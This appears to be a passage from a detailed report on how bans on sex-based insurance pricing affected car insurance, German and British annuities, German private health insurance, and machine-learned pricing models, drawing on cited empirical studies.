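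Attempts to predict a driver's sex from telematics data have so far been tentative. *A Choquet Fuzzy Integral Vertical Bagging Classifier for Mobile Telematics Data Analysis* (2019) proposes a way to infer it from a phone's movement sensors and GPS, and notes that earlier work had not done so reliably. Even very accurate prediction would not by itself show that an insurer was using driving data as a proxy for sex, because there is no proxy effect if men and women who drive alike cost the same to insure.

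The same variable can both measure risk directly and act as a proxy for sex. If men also cost insurers more than women who drive the same distance, because their accidents are more serious, omitting sex would add a proxy effect to the surcharge for long distances, as it did to the engine surcharge in the earlier example. Location data are even harder to classify. They measure how much someone drives in towns, which affects accident risk, but they may also show that a car is parked outside a dental surgery every weekday. A flexible model could use that pattern to infer the driver's occupation and, indirectly, their probable sex.

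A regulator would need the driving records to investigate this, but few people outside the companies have them. Guillen, Pérez-Marín and Nielsen complain that lack of access to data has slowed research on driving behaviour, even though companies have recorded a massive amount.

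## Pension annuities in Germany under unisex pricing

When sex was banned as a rating factor, car insurers still had dozens of others, but annuity providers had almost none. According to *Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009), British providers priced annuities almost entirely on the buyer's age and sex. German insurers did much the same. Because few variables could stand in for sex, the main questions about annuities are how large the unisex pension was and whether men kept buying.

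### How a single price moves money from men to women

An annuity pays an income for life, so the insurer uses money left over from buyers who die early to pay those who live longer than expected. If a man and a woman each pay €120,000 at 65, and men live another 20 years on average and women another 24, then, ignoring interest and costs, the insurer can pay the man €500 a month and the woman €417. Each can expect to receive €120,000 in total.

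If equal numbers of men and women buy annuities and the insurer must pay them the same, it can pay each of them €455 a month. The average man then receives about €109,000 over his retirement and the average woman €131,000, so unisex pricing moves about €11,000, on average, from each man to each woman. The *Norris* ruling had already imposed this kind of transfer on American employers' pension schemes.

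The transfer depends on men continuing to buy. If women made up three-quarters of the buyers, the pension would fall to €435. If all the men left, it would return to €417, leaving women no better off than under sex-based pricing.

### The Riester reform of 2006

In 2001 Germany introduced subsidised private pensions, known as Riester pensions after the labour minister Walter Riester. The government intended them to replace part of the state pension. Unlike the state pension, Riester pensions paid women less than men for the same contributions, and critics objected. Opponents of unisex pricing warned that it would drive away people who expected to die earlier. In July 2004 parliament made unisex pricing a condition of the subsidy for contracts signed after December 2005. Insurers could still price ordinary, unsubsidised annuities by sex until December 2012.

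*Mandatory Unisex Policies and Annuity Pricing* (von Gaudecker and Weber, 2006) compares offers from all 28 insurers in the market to the same customer, a single person born in 1956 who would save for 15 years and retire at 65. One set of contracts was signed in December 2005 and the other in January 2006, and all started on 1 January 2006. The legal cap on guaranteed interest was the same for both sets, and the supervisory authority watched costs closely, so little except the pricing rule should have changed.

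| Average guaranteed monthly pension | Signed December 2005 | Signed January 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | €60.34 | €55.93 | −7.3% |
| Woman | €55.28 | €55.93 | +1.2% |

Men had made about 60% of the contributions to these contracts in December 2004. If that mix had continued, pooling the two old prices would have produced a pension of about €58.20. Women would have gained 5% and men would have lost less than 4%. The actual pension was €55.93, so women received less than a quarter of that gain and men lost twice as much as they would have. A pension of €55.93 makes sense if the insurer expected about 86% of contributions to come from women.

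The researchers infer that insurers expected men to stop buying. They support this with the money's worth ratio, which divides the expected value of a pension's payments by what the customer pays in. Before the reform the ratio was 100.5% for men and 102.9% for women, because the subsidy covered the insurers' costs. Afterwards it was 92.5% for men and 103.0% for women. Men could get about the same value from ordinary annuities, which were more flexible and still priced to reflect men's shorter lives, so they had little reason to choose a Riester pension.

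### Other explanations for the low unisex pension

Insurers might also have chosen a low pension because they did not know how many of their customers would be women. A car insurer that misjudges its customers can change its prices at the next renewal, but an annuity provider has to honour a guaranteed pension for decades. *Unisex pricing of German participating life annuities* (Bruszas, Kaschützke and colleagues, 2015) simulated an insurer with 10,000 annuity customers. Assuming fewer women when setting the price raised the insurer's risk of failure by up to two percentage points, while assuming more women raised its expected return by up to one point. Overestimating the share of women is therefore safer and more profitable, unless competitors offer a better pension.

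Competition doesn't seem to have been strong. The highest and lowest guaranteed pensions for the same customer differed by €7 a month before the reform and by €10 after it. Von Gaudecker and Weber took such differences between nearly identical products as a sign that customers paid little attention to price. Some insurers may have used the reform to widen their margins.

The 2006 prices fit all three explanations, but later data on who bought help distinguish them. Jaspersen, Richter and Soika (2015), in *On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation*, studied contracts that one large insurer sold in Germany between 2011 and 2014. Women bought 53% of its Riester contracts, far below the 86% that the 2006 prices implied. The figure covers only one insurer and counts contracts rather than money, but it suggests that many more men kept buying than insurers had allowed for. With 53% women, pooling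 the old prices would have produced a pension almost 3% higher than the one insurers offered, though customers may have recovered part of the difference through their share of the insurers' profits.

After the European ban took effect in December 2012, men could no longer switch to an annuity priced by sex. Unisex pensions then settled further above women's old level than they had in 2006, as would be expected if insurers in 2006 had feared this switch. Bruszas and colleagues collected most of the quotes on the German market for a 67-year-old with €100,000. The median monthly pension rose 5% for women, from €373 to €390, and fell 7% for men, from €420 to €390. After allowing for costs, Bruszas and colleagues calculate that insurers were pricing for a pool that was 65% women.

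The fear that men would leave probably explains part of the 2006 result, but it cannot explain all of it, because 65% still looks cautious. In the data from Jaspersen and colleagues, women bought 34% of ordinary annuities before the ban and 48% after it, although these annuities were of a different kind from the one quoted. By 2012, insurers also had six years of experience with unisex Riester pensions, which should have made them less uncertain about a mixed pool.

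Von Gaudecker and Weber had expected their finding to hold for a general ban too, and concluded that unisex pricing had little justification on equity grounds in private annuities. The 2012 quotes are more favourable to the policy, since the typical woman gained about four times as much in percentage terms as in 2006. But the highest pension on offer to women fell from €406 to €397, so a woman who compared every quote would have got a slightly higher pension before the ban.

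### Sorting customers by life expectancy

Insurers can also respond to a ban by changing what they sell. Suppose an insurer offers two annuities, one that pays the same amount for life and one that pays more at first but less in old age. People who expect to live long, more of whom are women, will tend to prefer the level annuity. The insurer can then charge more for it without asking anyone's sex. The choice of contract becomes a partial proxy for sex, much as engine size does in car insurance.

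Finkelstein and colleagues estimated how much of the redistribution this could undo. They modeled the British market, where people had to turn much of their pension savings into an annuity. They used records of 12,160 people who bought one at 65. The model divides buyers into a short-lived type, who live another 8.8 years on average, and a long-lived type, who live another 23.2. About 82% of women and 61% of men are the long-lived type.

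If everyone had to buy the same level annuity, a ban would give each woman the equivalent of 7.1% of her retirement savings, assuming equal numbers of men and women. If insurers redesigned their contracts, the gain could be as low as 3.4% in the model's central case. This minimum varies from 2.1% to 4.1% depending on how strongly people dislike risk. The researchers calculated a minimum because they did not try to predict which of several possible outcomes the market would reach.

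The results depend heavily on whether buyers can save. A long-lived woman could choose the annuity that starts high and save some of the early payments for her nineties. This makes it harder for insurers to separate long-lived from short-lived customers, so they have to offer the long-lived a better deal to keep them in the level annuity. If nobody could save, an insurer could offer an annuity with payments that stay almost level until about age 97 and then drop sharply. Only short-lived customers would want it, and the ban would redistribute nothing.

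Unlike the annuities in the model, most real British annuities paid a level amount, and the few others paid amounts that rose over time. The model also requires everyone to buy an annuity, so it cannot show what happens when men can refuse.

The rules for Germany's Riester pensions did not allow payments to fall over time, which ruled out the contract that appeals most to people who expect to die early. Insurers could still vary the length of a guaranteed payment period and how they paid out profits, but von Gaudecker and Weber found similar price changes whichever options the customer chose. No insurer offered more types of contract after the reform than before. A man who disliked the unisex price could not pick a contract better suited to a shorter life, so he had to accept the price or save in some other way.

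### What German buyers chose after the European ban

Jaspersen and colleagues studied variable annuities, in which the customer's savings go into investment funds until retirement. Buyers chose a fund with 30%, 50% or 70% in shares, and the insurer guaranteed a minimum pension if the fund did badly. The guarantee cost more with a riskier fund, and it cost women more than men because the insurer would have to pay a woman's minimum pension for longer.

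Buyers also chose a guarantee period of up to 30 years. If they died within it, the insurer paid their heirs the pension for the rest of the period. This option cost men more because they were more likely to die before the period ended.

Unisex pricing therefore made risky funds cheaper for women and more expensive for men, and made long guarantee periods more expensive for women and cheaper for men. In theory, women should have moved to riskier funds and shorter guarantee periods, and men to safer funds and longer periods.

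The sample had 18,764 contracts. The ban changed the pricing of the 5,924 ordinary contracts. The other 12,840 were Riester contracts, which already had unisex prices and served as the control group. The table shows the change among buyers of ordinary contracts relative to the change among Riester buyers, adjusted for age and other characteristics.

| Choice | Women, predicted | Women, estimated | Men, predicted | Men, estimated |
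|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings held in shares | More | 3.1 points less | Less | 3.4 points less |
| Guarantee period | Shorter | 0.3 years shorter | Longer | 0.8 years shorter |

Women's choice of funds and men's choice of guarantee period both changed in the opposite direction to what the theory predicts. The effect on funds is fairly large, about four times the difference between men's and women's choices in Riester contracts. The differences between men's and women's reactions were not statistically significant, so Jaspersen and colleagues conclude that both reacted alike. This is convincing for funds, where the two estimates are nearly equal, but less convincing for the guarantee period, where the estimate for women is only a third of the estimate for men.

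The "less" in the table means less relative to Riester contracts. The average proportion of savings invested in shares fell only from 44.1% to 42.9% among ordinary contracts, while it rose from 36.7% to 39.4% among Riester contracts, which accounts for about two-thirds of the relative change. Guarantee periods lengthened in both groups, but much more in Riester contracts. The estimates are right only if buyers of ordinary annuities would otherwise have followed the same trend as Riester buyers, who often had lower incomes and received a subsidy. When the analysis was limited to the newest version of the contracts, the estimated effect on men's choice of funds fell to 1.9 points and the effect on their guarantee period to 0.7 years, both with weaker statistical support.

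The researchers' tentative explanation is bad publicity. The German insurers' association had warned that unisex pricing would on average burden both sexes, and the tabloid *Bild* told its readers that everybody would now pay more. These warnings may have led customers to buy less from insurers. The researchers call this speculation because they had no data to test it, and they expect any such effect to fade as public attention moves on.

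The researchers also suggest that unisex pricing may cause less adverse selection than theory predicts, because buyers did not respond to the new prices as expected. But their evidence concerns choices within a contract, and men who disliked the unisex price could choose not to buy one. Women's share of ordinary contracts rose from 34% to 48%, which is the change adverse selection would produce in an annuity market. The researchers didn't attribute the rise to adverse selection, noting that women's incomes were rising and that sales agents' incentives may have changed. A general trend among women doesn't explain the rise very well, though, because their share of Riester contracts hardly changed.

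At the Riester prices of December 2005, raising the share of women from 34% to 48% would lower a pooled pension by only about 1.2%. The old pensions for men and women differed by only about 9%, so men's departure alone could not lower the unisex pension far below the level most insurers had already chosen in 2006.

### British annuities after 2012

British men had fewer ways to avoid the unisex price, because most people with pension savings bought an annuity when they retired, but they could buy early. Since 2007, men had made up about 70% of annuity buyers at the insurer Aviva. *The surprising effect of the EU Gender directive on annuity sales* (Bolton, 2013) reports that their share began to rise in August 2012 as men brought their retirement forward, which depressed the market until May or June 2013. Bolton, who ran Aviva's retirement business, thought the publicity had prompted more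 people to buy early than the price change alone justified. Von Gaudecker and Weber had heard of a similar rush among German men in late 2005 but had no figures. Comparing the number of buyers just before and after a ban will therefore exaggerate how many men it permanently deterred.

With so many men in the pool, a unisex pension should be closer to the men's old level. The Pensions Policy Institute (2004) had predicted this for Britain, expecting women's best rates to improve by up to 10% and men's to worsen by up to 3%. Aquilina, Baker and Majer (2014), economists at Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, later measured what happened in *The value for money of annuities and other retirement income strategies*. They calculated money's worth ratios from average quotes for 65-year-olds.

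| Savings used to buy the annuity | Men, 2006–2012 | Men, 2013 to June 2014 | Women, 2006–2012 | Women, 2013 to June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | 94.0% | 91.4% | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| £10,000 | 87.7% | 82.3% | 86.7% | 87.4% |

In both rows, women's value for money improved by about 7% relative to men's. Quotes from the data company Moneyfacts point to a similar change. *Annuity income suffers biggest fall since 1998* (Loddington, 2013) reports that annuity income at age 65 fell during 2012 by 11.5% for men but only 6.1% for women, whom the switch to unisex pricing partly protected.

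The ratios are less informative about how much of the 7% came from women gaining and how much from men losing. With £50,000, women gained more than men lost, roughly as the Pensions Policy Institute had expected. With £10,000, men lost a lot and women gained almost nothing, as in Germany in 2006. But anything that changed the value of all annuities would move both sexes' ratios in the same direction, and several such changes happened at about the same time. From January 2013, for example, new rules removed advisers' commission from the price of annuities sold with advice, which should have improved their value.

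Enhanced annuities, which pay more to people in poor health, grew from 13% of the market in 2008 to 32% in 2012. This growth came before unisex pricing took effect, so it was not a reaction to the new prices. It left the standard annuities that Aquilina and colleagues measured with healthier customers, who cost insurers more. Insurers selling enhanced annuities sort buyers by life expectancy using medical evidence instead of the buyer's choice of payment pattern.

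Britain also has no long record of how men responded. In its 2014 Budget, the government announced that retirees would have far more freedom in using their pension savings. A later fall in the number of men buying annuities could therefore be due to unisex pricing, the new alternatives, or both.

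## Private health insurance in Germany after the ban

A German man who dislikes the unisex price of private health insurance can usually stay in the public system, which never priced on sex. The ban could therefore change who belonged to the public system, even though it did not regulate that system.

### Who may choose between the two systems

Most Germans have social health insurance. Its insurers must accept every applicant, base premiums on income rather than health, and cover family members without an income for free. About 10% of the population has private insurance instead. Private insurers check applicants' health, may refuse to cover them, and set premiums according to risk. Until December 2012, the risk factors included sex. Private insurers cannot drop a customer they have accepted, and may reassess the risk only if the customer changes plans. Doctors earn more from private patients,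 who also wait less for treatment.

The only people who may leave social insurance are civil servants, the self-employed, employees who earn more than a threshold, and "mini-jobbers" (part-time workers who in 2017 could earn up to €450 a month). The threshold for employees was €57,600 a year in 2017 and is €77,400 in 2026, according to guidance from the public insurer TK. AktienCheck's *Sozialversicherung 2027* (2026) reports that the cabinet has approved €84,150 for 2027, but the Bundesrat, the upper house, had not yet consented in mid-November.

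The financial incentive to insure privately differs between these groups. Civil servants receive a large subsidy if they insure privately and pay the full contribution if they don't. In both systems, employees split the cost equally with their employer and the self-employed pay all of it.

Returning to social insurance is much harder than leaving it, because a privately insured person must have an income below the threshold and be no older than 55. Without these limits, people could buy cheap private cover while young and healthy and return when they became expensive to insure. Raising the threshold would normally push some employees back into social insurance, but TK (2026) says that those privately insured on 31 December 2026 can generally stay private.

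### How the ban changed who left social insurance

In *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection*, Huang and Salm (2020) measured movement between social and private health insurance. They used data for 2004 to 2015 from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a representative annual survey of the population. Their sample had about 110,000 yearly observations of 25,758 people aged 26 to 54. In an average year, 1.2% of the men in social insurance switched to private cover, compared with 0.6% of the women.

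The ban changed prices for both sexes, so no unaffected group could serve as a control. Huang and Salm instead compared the difference between women and men before and after the ban:

effect = (women's rate − men's rate, after) − (women's rate − men's rate, before)

"Before" covers the years up to 2009, and "after" covers 2013 and 2014. The researchers estimated 2010, 2011 and 2012 separately, because people may have reacted to the Court's ruling before insurers had to comply. They also adjusted for age, education, income, type of job, family, health and willingness to take risks.

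Before the ban, women were 0.7 percentage points less likely than similar men to switch to private insurance in a given year. The ban narrowed this difference by 0.4 points. The margins of error in the table are 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group in social insurance | Women's switching rate compared with men's, before | Change after the ban | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
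| Everyone | 0.7 points lower | +0.4 points | ±0.2 |
| Employees | 0.4 points lower | +0.3 points | ±0.2 |
| Self-employed | 3.2 points lower | +3.7 points | ±2.2 |
| Mini-jobbers | 1.9 points lower | +2.2 points | ±1.4 |
| Civil servants | 3.6 points lower | −11.2 points | ±19 |

The overall effect looks small partly because most people in the sample earned too little to have a choice. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (Huang and Salm, 2018), an earlier version of the study, also reports results for people who could choose. Among them, women had been 2.0 points less likely than men to switch, and the ban narrowed the difference by 1.2 points. When Huang and Salm used another study's sample, which left out mini-jobbers, the estimate was 1.0 point and the statistical evidence was weaker.

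Self-employed people pay the whole premium themselves, so it makes sense that they reacted more than employees did. The result for mini-jobbers is less certain than its margin of error suggests, because the comparison depends on the choices of very few men. In the earlier version's data, only about one in seven of the mini-jobbers in social insurance were men.

In *Risk segmentation in the German health insurance market*, a summary for general readers, Huang and Salm write that the ban had no effect on civil servants, whose subsidies make private insurance the better deal at almost any price. That is plausible, but with only 630 observations and a margin of error of 19 points, the survey is too imprecise to confirm or refute it.

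The ban had no clear effect on switching from private back to social insurance. Women's rate of return fell by 1.1 points relative to men's, as expected if private cover had become a better deal for them, but the margin of error was larger than the estimate. So few people are allowed to return that even a strong wish to do so might not show up in the data.

### Whether something else narrowed the difference

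The estimate is right only if the difference between men and women would have stayed the same without the ban. Huang and Salm checked this by estimating the difference separately for each year from 2004 to 2011, and no year stood out statistically. A reform of child benefits took effect at about the same time as the ban, so they repeated the analysis without parents of children under three, and the result hardly changed.

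In the main model, women's switching rate also rose relative to men's in 2010, before the Court had ruled. The rise was 0.5 points, slightly more than after the ban. It was not significant at the 5% level and had disappeared by 2011, so chance alone can move the difference by as much as the ban is supposed to have done. The later rise is more convincing because it was 0.4 points in both 2013 and 2014.

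Many annuity buyers brought their purchases forward before the ban, but the survey shows no sign that men rushed to buy private health cover while it was still cheap. Women's switching rate relative to men's was almost the same in 2011 and 2012 as in the years up to 2009. A rush would have raised men's rate before the ban and lowered it afterwards, which could also have produced a false effect.

### Men's premiums rose and women's did not fall

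Before the ban, women paid about a sixth more for private health insurance than similar men. Afterward, women's premiums fell relative to men's, as the law intended. Huang and Salm estimate the relative fall at 5.8%, or 7.9% when civil servants are excluded.

After the ban, men's average premium rose strongly, while women's stayed close to its level before the ruling. Among people who were not civil servants, women's average premium rose too. The ban also narrowed the difference between men and women in switching to private insurance, because fewer men left social insurance. The share of men leaving dropped sharply, while the share of women leaving stayed level or declined slightly.

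Rising medical costs could explain why women's premiums did not fall, since they would have raised everyone's premiums. Adverse selection could also explain it, if enough men stayed away from private insurance. Insurers may also have priced cautiously, as British life insurers probably did. The survey can't distinguish between these causes because it records what people paid but not their cover, their share of medical bills or when they changed plans.

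The 5.8% is hard to interpret because the ban covered only new contracts. In the sample, about 75 people a year joined private insurance, while about 1,200 already had it, so two years of new contracts would cover little more than a tenth of private customers. Even if the whole premium difference between men and women disappeared from those contracts, women's average premium would fall by only about 2% relative to men's. Either many women with old contracts switched to unisex plans, which the rules allowed, or something besides the ban contributed. Women's relative premiums had also been unusually high in 2010, 8% above the normal difference, and the 2018 version warns that men's and women's premiums may already have been on different trends.

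The study also does not show whether other rating factors served as proxies for sex after the ban, because Huang and Salm had no data on how companies calculated their prices. A private health insurer that examines medical histories has far more potential proxies than an annuity provider.

### What the social insurers gained

Social insurers have long objected to losing healthy, well-paid members. *Private health insurance in Germany and Chile* argues that the loss of high earners undermines the solidarity the German system depends on. A man with a high income and few medical bills contributes much more than he costs, and the surplus helps pay for poorer and sicker members. If he stays because of the ban, the social insurers keep that surplus.

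The men who left social insurance seem to have been cheap to insure. In the 2018 version, men about to switch to private cover made 0.39 fewer doctor visits in three months than similar men who stayed. The difference among women was smaller and not statistically significant. Women also cost more than men in both systems. In private insurance, their average bills for treatment outside hospital were more than 50% higher than men's in 2012. Huang and Salm conclude from this that the ban improved the social insurers' pool and worsened the private insurers'.

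This conclusion depends on fewer men leaving, which the 0.4-point estimate alone cannot establish. Suppose every high earner contributes €7,000 a year, a man costs €2,000 and a woman €3,000, and 12 of every 1,000 men and 6 of every 1,000 women leave each year. The gap between men's and women's rates of leaving would narrow by 0.4 points if, because of the ban, either four of the 12 men stayed or four more women left. The social insurers would be €20,000 better off in the first case but €16,000 worse off in the second, even though the average medical cost of their remaining members would fall slightly.

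The raw switching rates suggest the first case, but the comparison between men and women removes anything that affects both equally, so it cannot show why men's rate fell. If rising private premiums would have discouraged both sexes anyway, the ban may have mainly kept women switching at the old rate, which is closer to the second case. The first case is the more natural reading because men's premiums rose so much more than women's, but it has less statistical support than the 0.4-point estimate.

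Any effect would build up slowly. If four more men per 1,000 stayed each year, the difference would reach about 40 per 1,000 after a decade, because few who leave can come back. The survey data cover only the first two years.

Huang and Salm used doctor visits to test their conclusion that the private pool had worsened. They would have preferred health spending, but the survey doesn't record it, and the official statistics for both systems changed their methods during the period. If the pool had worsened, its members should have visited doctors more often relative to members of social insurance. The estimate was 0.12 fewer visits in three months, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against their conclusion, because a count of visits ignores what each visit costs, and customers who joined before the ban still made up most of the private pool. Insurers might also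 have raised patients' share of the bills, which would discourage visits, and the women who joined may have been healthier than average.

### Whether a single price is inefficient

Geruso (2017) argues in *Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets* that subsidies alone cannot solve adverse selection under unisex pricing if men and women who cost the same to insure value insurance differently. Many economists have held that suitable subsidies are enough.

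Insurance is efficient, in his sense, when people buy it if and only if it is worth more to them than it costs the insurer. Suppose that extra cover costs the insurer $200 for healthy people and $400 for sick people, but the insurer cannot charge them different prices. Women value the cover at $50 more than it costs, and men at $50 less, so it is efficient for all the women and none of the men to buy it. A price of $250 attracts every woman, but also the sick men, who value the cover at $350 when it costs $400. A price above $350 keeps the men out but also loses the healthy women, who value the cover at only $250. No single price gives the efficient result, but charging women $250 and men $360 does.

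Geruso tested the idea using the health records of a large American employer, which offered its workers a basic and a more generous plan. Federal law required the employer to charge men and women the same, so differences in their choices could not come from different prices. Overall, 35% of workers chose the generous plan. Among workers with the same expected medical costs, women were 3 percentage points more likely than men to choose it. In his model, the extra cover was worth $178 more to a woman than to a man facing the same risk.

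He then calculated that the most efficient extra charge for the generous plan was $210 for men and $310 for women, or $255 if both had to pay the same. Women should pay more here, unlike in the example above, because their medical costs were also higher and tastes varied widely within each sex. The $100 difference therefore partly reflects the cost difference that a ban is meant to spread.

Charging men and women separate prices adds very little efficiency. Moving from an assumed starting charge of $695 to the best single price gained $24.57 per worker, and moving to separate prices raised the gain to $24.86, a difference of 29 cents. Under separate prices, every woman who chose the generous plan would pay $55 more than under the best single price, and every man who chose it would pay $45 less, so nearly the whole effect would be a transfer from women to men.

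Geruso cautions that the loss from a single price could be much larger where the alternative is no insurance. His two plans were both fairly generous, so choosing the wrong one did little harm. That warning matters less in Germany, where a man who turns down private cover stays insured. A healthy high earner may also go private mainly to avoid subsidising other people, without valuing the cover at more than it costs, so a price that discourages him might cause little loss.

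The case for a single price is that people should not have to pay more for medical care because they belong to a group that needs more of it. *A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization* describes this as the purpose of premium rules in many countries, which keep cover affordable for expensive patients by having cheaper ones pay part of the cost. Geruso accepts that regulators may prefer equity, but wants them to recognise what they give up for it. He adds that pricing on sex, unlike pricing on health, does not raise people's premiums when they fall ill. That makes it less harmful, but a woman still pays more throughout the years when women's costs are higher. When the measured gain is 29 cents a year, the equity case is clearly stronger. The choice would be harder if a single price led many men to go without insurance.

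The United States banned sex-based premiums for individual health insurance in 2014, under the Affordable Care Act. Employers' plans had been subject to similar rules for decades. The new ban's effect is hard to isolate because, as Geruso describes, the same law also stopped insurers on its new marketplaces from pricing on medical history and, in most states, limited premiums for the oldest customers to three times those for the youngest. It also gave buyers tax subsidies and compensated insurers whose customers were expensive. A young man's premium could therefore rise because he now shared a price with women, with sick people or with older customers, while a subsidy reduced what he paid. Montana might offer a comparison, since it already required unisex premiums. Changes that appeared in neighbouring states in 2014 but not in Montana could be due to the ban on pricing by sex, provided the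 other reforms affected Montana and its neighbours in the same way.

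## Machine-learned insurance prices that never see sex

When researchers removed sex from the German car insurer's tariff, they could see the weight on engine power, in euros per kilowatt, go up. Machine-learning models often have no such weight. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, describe a surge in the use of these models over the previous decade for products other than life insurance. One type, the neural network, passes a customer's details through layers of adjustable numbers and finds useful combinations of factors without an actuary specifying them. Insurers can still comply with a ban by leaving sex out, but this tends to remove less of its influence as models become more flexible and take in more data.

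### How weak clues to sex add up

In the first engine example, 60% of men and 40% of women had large engines, and leaving sex out of the model restored 4% of the difference that sex itself had made to the price. Suppose the insurer has n such yes-or-no facts, each true of 60% of men and 40% of women, and each unrelated to the others among people of the same sex. In a linear model, leaving sex out then restores n/(n + 24) of the difference, which is 4% with one fact, 29% with ten, half with 24 and 68% with 50. Lindholm and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper on discrimination-free pricing that car insurers selling directly to customers typically use more than 50 factors.

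Real factors overlap, so each extra one adds less information about a customer's sex. If people with powerful cars also drive further, for instance, knowing how far they drive adds little to knowing what car they have. Eleven of the imaginary facts would identify a customer's sex correctly 75% of the time, whereas the 11 real factors in Abootalebi and colleagues' European portfolio did so 58% of the time.

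A flexible model can also use facts that predict sex only in combination. Suppose half of each sex drives at night and half of each sex has a large car, but the night drivers with large cars are all men and the daytime drivers with large cars are all women. Neither fact alone is correlated with sex, so a regulator who checked the factors one by one would find no proxy. A neural network could exploit the pattern, but a formula with a single weight per factor could not.

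Lindholm and colleagues show the effect with 100,000 simulated health insurance customers. Only women aged 20 to 40 had birth-related claims, about 22 a year for every 100 of them, and smoking did not affect these claims. But 80% of smokers were women, against 30% of non-smokers, so a neural network trained without sex predicted more birth claims for smokers. A perfectly accurate model without sex would predict about 18 a year per 100 smokers aged 20 to 40 and 7 per 100 non-smokers. A 30-year-old man who smoked would therefore pay over two and a half times as much towards births as one who didn't. A simpler regression without sex also overcharged smokers, but it could not limit the extra charge to people aged 20 to 40. The network predicted claims more accurately than the regression and recovered more of the effect of sex.

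The most direct test of a neural network on a real insurer's data concerns ethnicity. *A new method for discrimination free insurance pricing and real-world impacts* (Richman, 2022) used car insurance records from about the year 2000, with 19 ordinary rating factors, about 166,000 years of cover and 42,000 claims. The insurer had recorded each customer's ethnicity as one of five groups. Average prices by age were almost the same whether or not the network used ethnicity, and Richman concludes that the other factors reveal it. This is weak evidence, because any model that predicts well has to match the average claims at each age. It is more informative to compare the price when ethnicity is left out with the price when it is averaged out, since the two should be equal if the other factors carry no information about ethnicity. The difference exceeded 5% of the price for younger customers in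 one group and was slight for the largest group.

In the real portfolios described earlier, proxy effects for sex were small except among the youngest and oldest drivers. None of those studies used close to 50 factors, so it is still unknown how much of the effect of sex a modern tariff recovers.

More data can also reduce how much other inputs act as proxies for sex by explaining the sex difference in claims, as distance driven largely did in the telematics studies. Leaving sex out has less effect when the model uses inputs that identify the customer without measuring the risk.

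### Averaging out sex, step by step

The 2022 paper adds a final step to the averaging rule described earlier, correcting the prices so that they cover total claims. In its invented example, women who smoked made 32 claims in 133 years of cover, and men who smoked made 4 in 24. Among non-smokers, women made 28 claims in 131 years and men made 48 in 301. The table gives the resulting prices as expected claims per 100 years of cover.

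| Pricing method | Smoker | Non-smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Sex used, woman | 24.1 | 21.4 |
| Sex used, man | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Omission | 22.9 | 17.6 |
| Averaging out | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| Averaging out, total corrected | 20.2 | 18.6 |

Women account for 44.8% of the cover, so the averaged price for a smoker is 44.8% of 24.1 plus 55.2% of 16.7. The averaged prices would pay for 110.8 claims, but there were 112. The insurer could add to every price, as in Oxera's example, or change the weights. The table shows that pricing everyone as 48.3% woman collects exactly enough. In the larger simulation, the averaged prices fell short by only 0.2%.

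Women made 53.6% of the claims and would pay that share of the premiums if the insurer priced on sex. They pay 47.8% under omission and 45.7% under averaging out. The last figure is still slightly above their share of the cover because women are more likely to smoke than men.

Averaging out sex does not always lower smokers' prices. When Lindholm and colleagues changed the simulation so that only 20% of smokers were women, most smokers belonged to the sex that claimed less, so leaving sex out of the model made smoking look less risky than it was. Averaging out raised smokers' prices because it restores each permitted factor's own effect.

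Averaging works worst where proxies are strongest. More than half the weight in the averaged price for smokers falls on men who smoke, and the estimate for them rests on only four claims, so chance could easily make it wrong by half. When a proxy is nearly perfect, the insurer has almost no data on the other sex, as with female plasterers. The paper's extreme case is a degree from a girls' college, where the data contain no men and so provide no price "as a man". The insurer could drop that factor or assume that sex changes costs by the same percentage for everyone, but its data could not confirm that assumption for a group with no men.

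### When the insurer knows the sex of only some customers

An insurer that averages sex out of its prices has to keep recording it, as the German researchers noted. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* calls this an apparent paradox. The problem is manageable for sex, which European insurers are still allowed to ask about. It is harder for ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, because customers may find the question intrusive or answer untruthfully, and collecting the answers could be open to legal challenge in some places.

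The multi-task network needs less data. It consists of two networks that run side by side and use only the permitted facts. One produces two prices for each customer, as a man and as a woman, and the other estimates the probability that the customer is a woman. Weighting the two prices by that probability gives the omission price. During training, a customer of known sex helps correct the price for that sex and the estimated probability. Every customer, including those of unknown sex, helps correct the omission price, because the insurer knows what they claimed. To set premiums, the insurer discards the individual probabilities and averages the two prices with the same weights for everyone.

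The researchers tested this on another 100,000 simulated health policies, deleting the record of sex for between 10% and 90% of customers. An ordinary network trained only on the complete records did about as well as the multi-task network when at least half the records were complete. With fewer complete records, the multi-task network was more accurate, and its averaged prices got only slightly worse as the researchers deleted more data.

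The researchers also tested data in which sex was missing more often for some customers than for others, as would probably happen in practice. In the hardest case, it was missing for 90% of smokers aged up to 45, most of whom were women, and for 70% of everyone else. Women made up 45% of all customers but only 40.3% of those whose sex was recorded. The multi-task network estimated their share at 44.9%. Its error was about a quarter higher than when sex was missing at random for 70% of customers, while the ordinary network's was about two-thirds higher.

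This test was easier than real conditions because the gaps depended only on age and smoking, which were both inputs to the network. The researchers suggest offering a discount to customers who disclose protected information. If women who expect to claim are less willing than other women to disclose their sex, the network cannot detect this. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses a related case, in which the insurer has only a privacy-protected version of the attribute.

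### The cost in accuracy

Averaging out predicts claims less well than omission because it discards the information that proxies carry about sex. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* measures the difference in simulated data, where the true risks are known. Omission was less accurate than using sex, and averaging out made that loss of accuracy 25% larger, so most of the loss came from the ban itself.

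Omitting sex from the model recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that the insurer lost when sex had no influence at all. The squaring rule from the German study predicts almost the same figure, since the correlation between smoking and sex in these data is 0.46 and its square is 21%. The rule also implies that as models improve, averaging out loses more accuracy compared with omission. An insurer whose other factors identified sex almost perfectly would lose hardly any accuracy by omitting it, and would lose the most by switching to averaging out.

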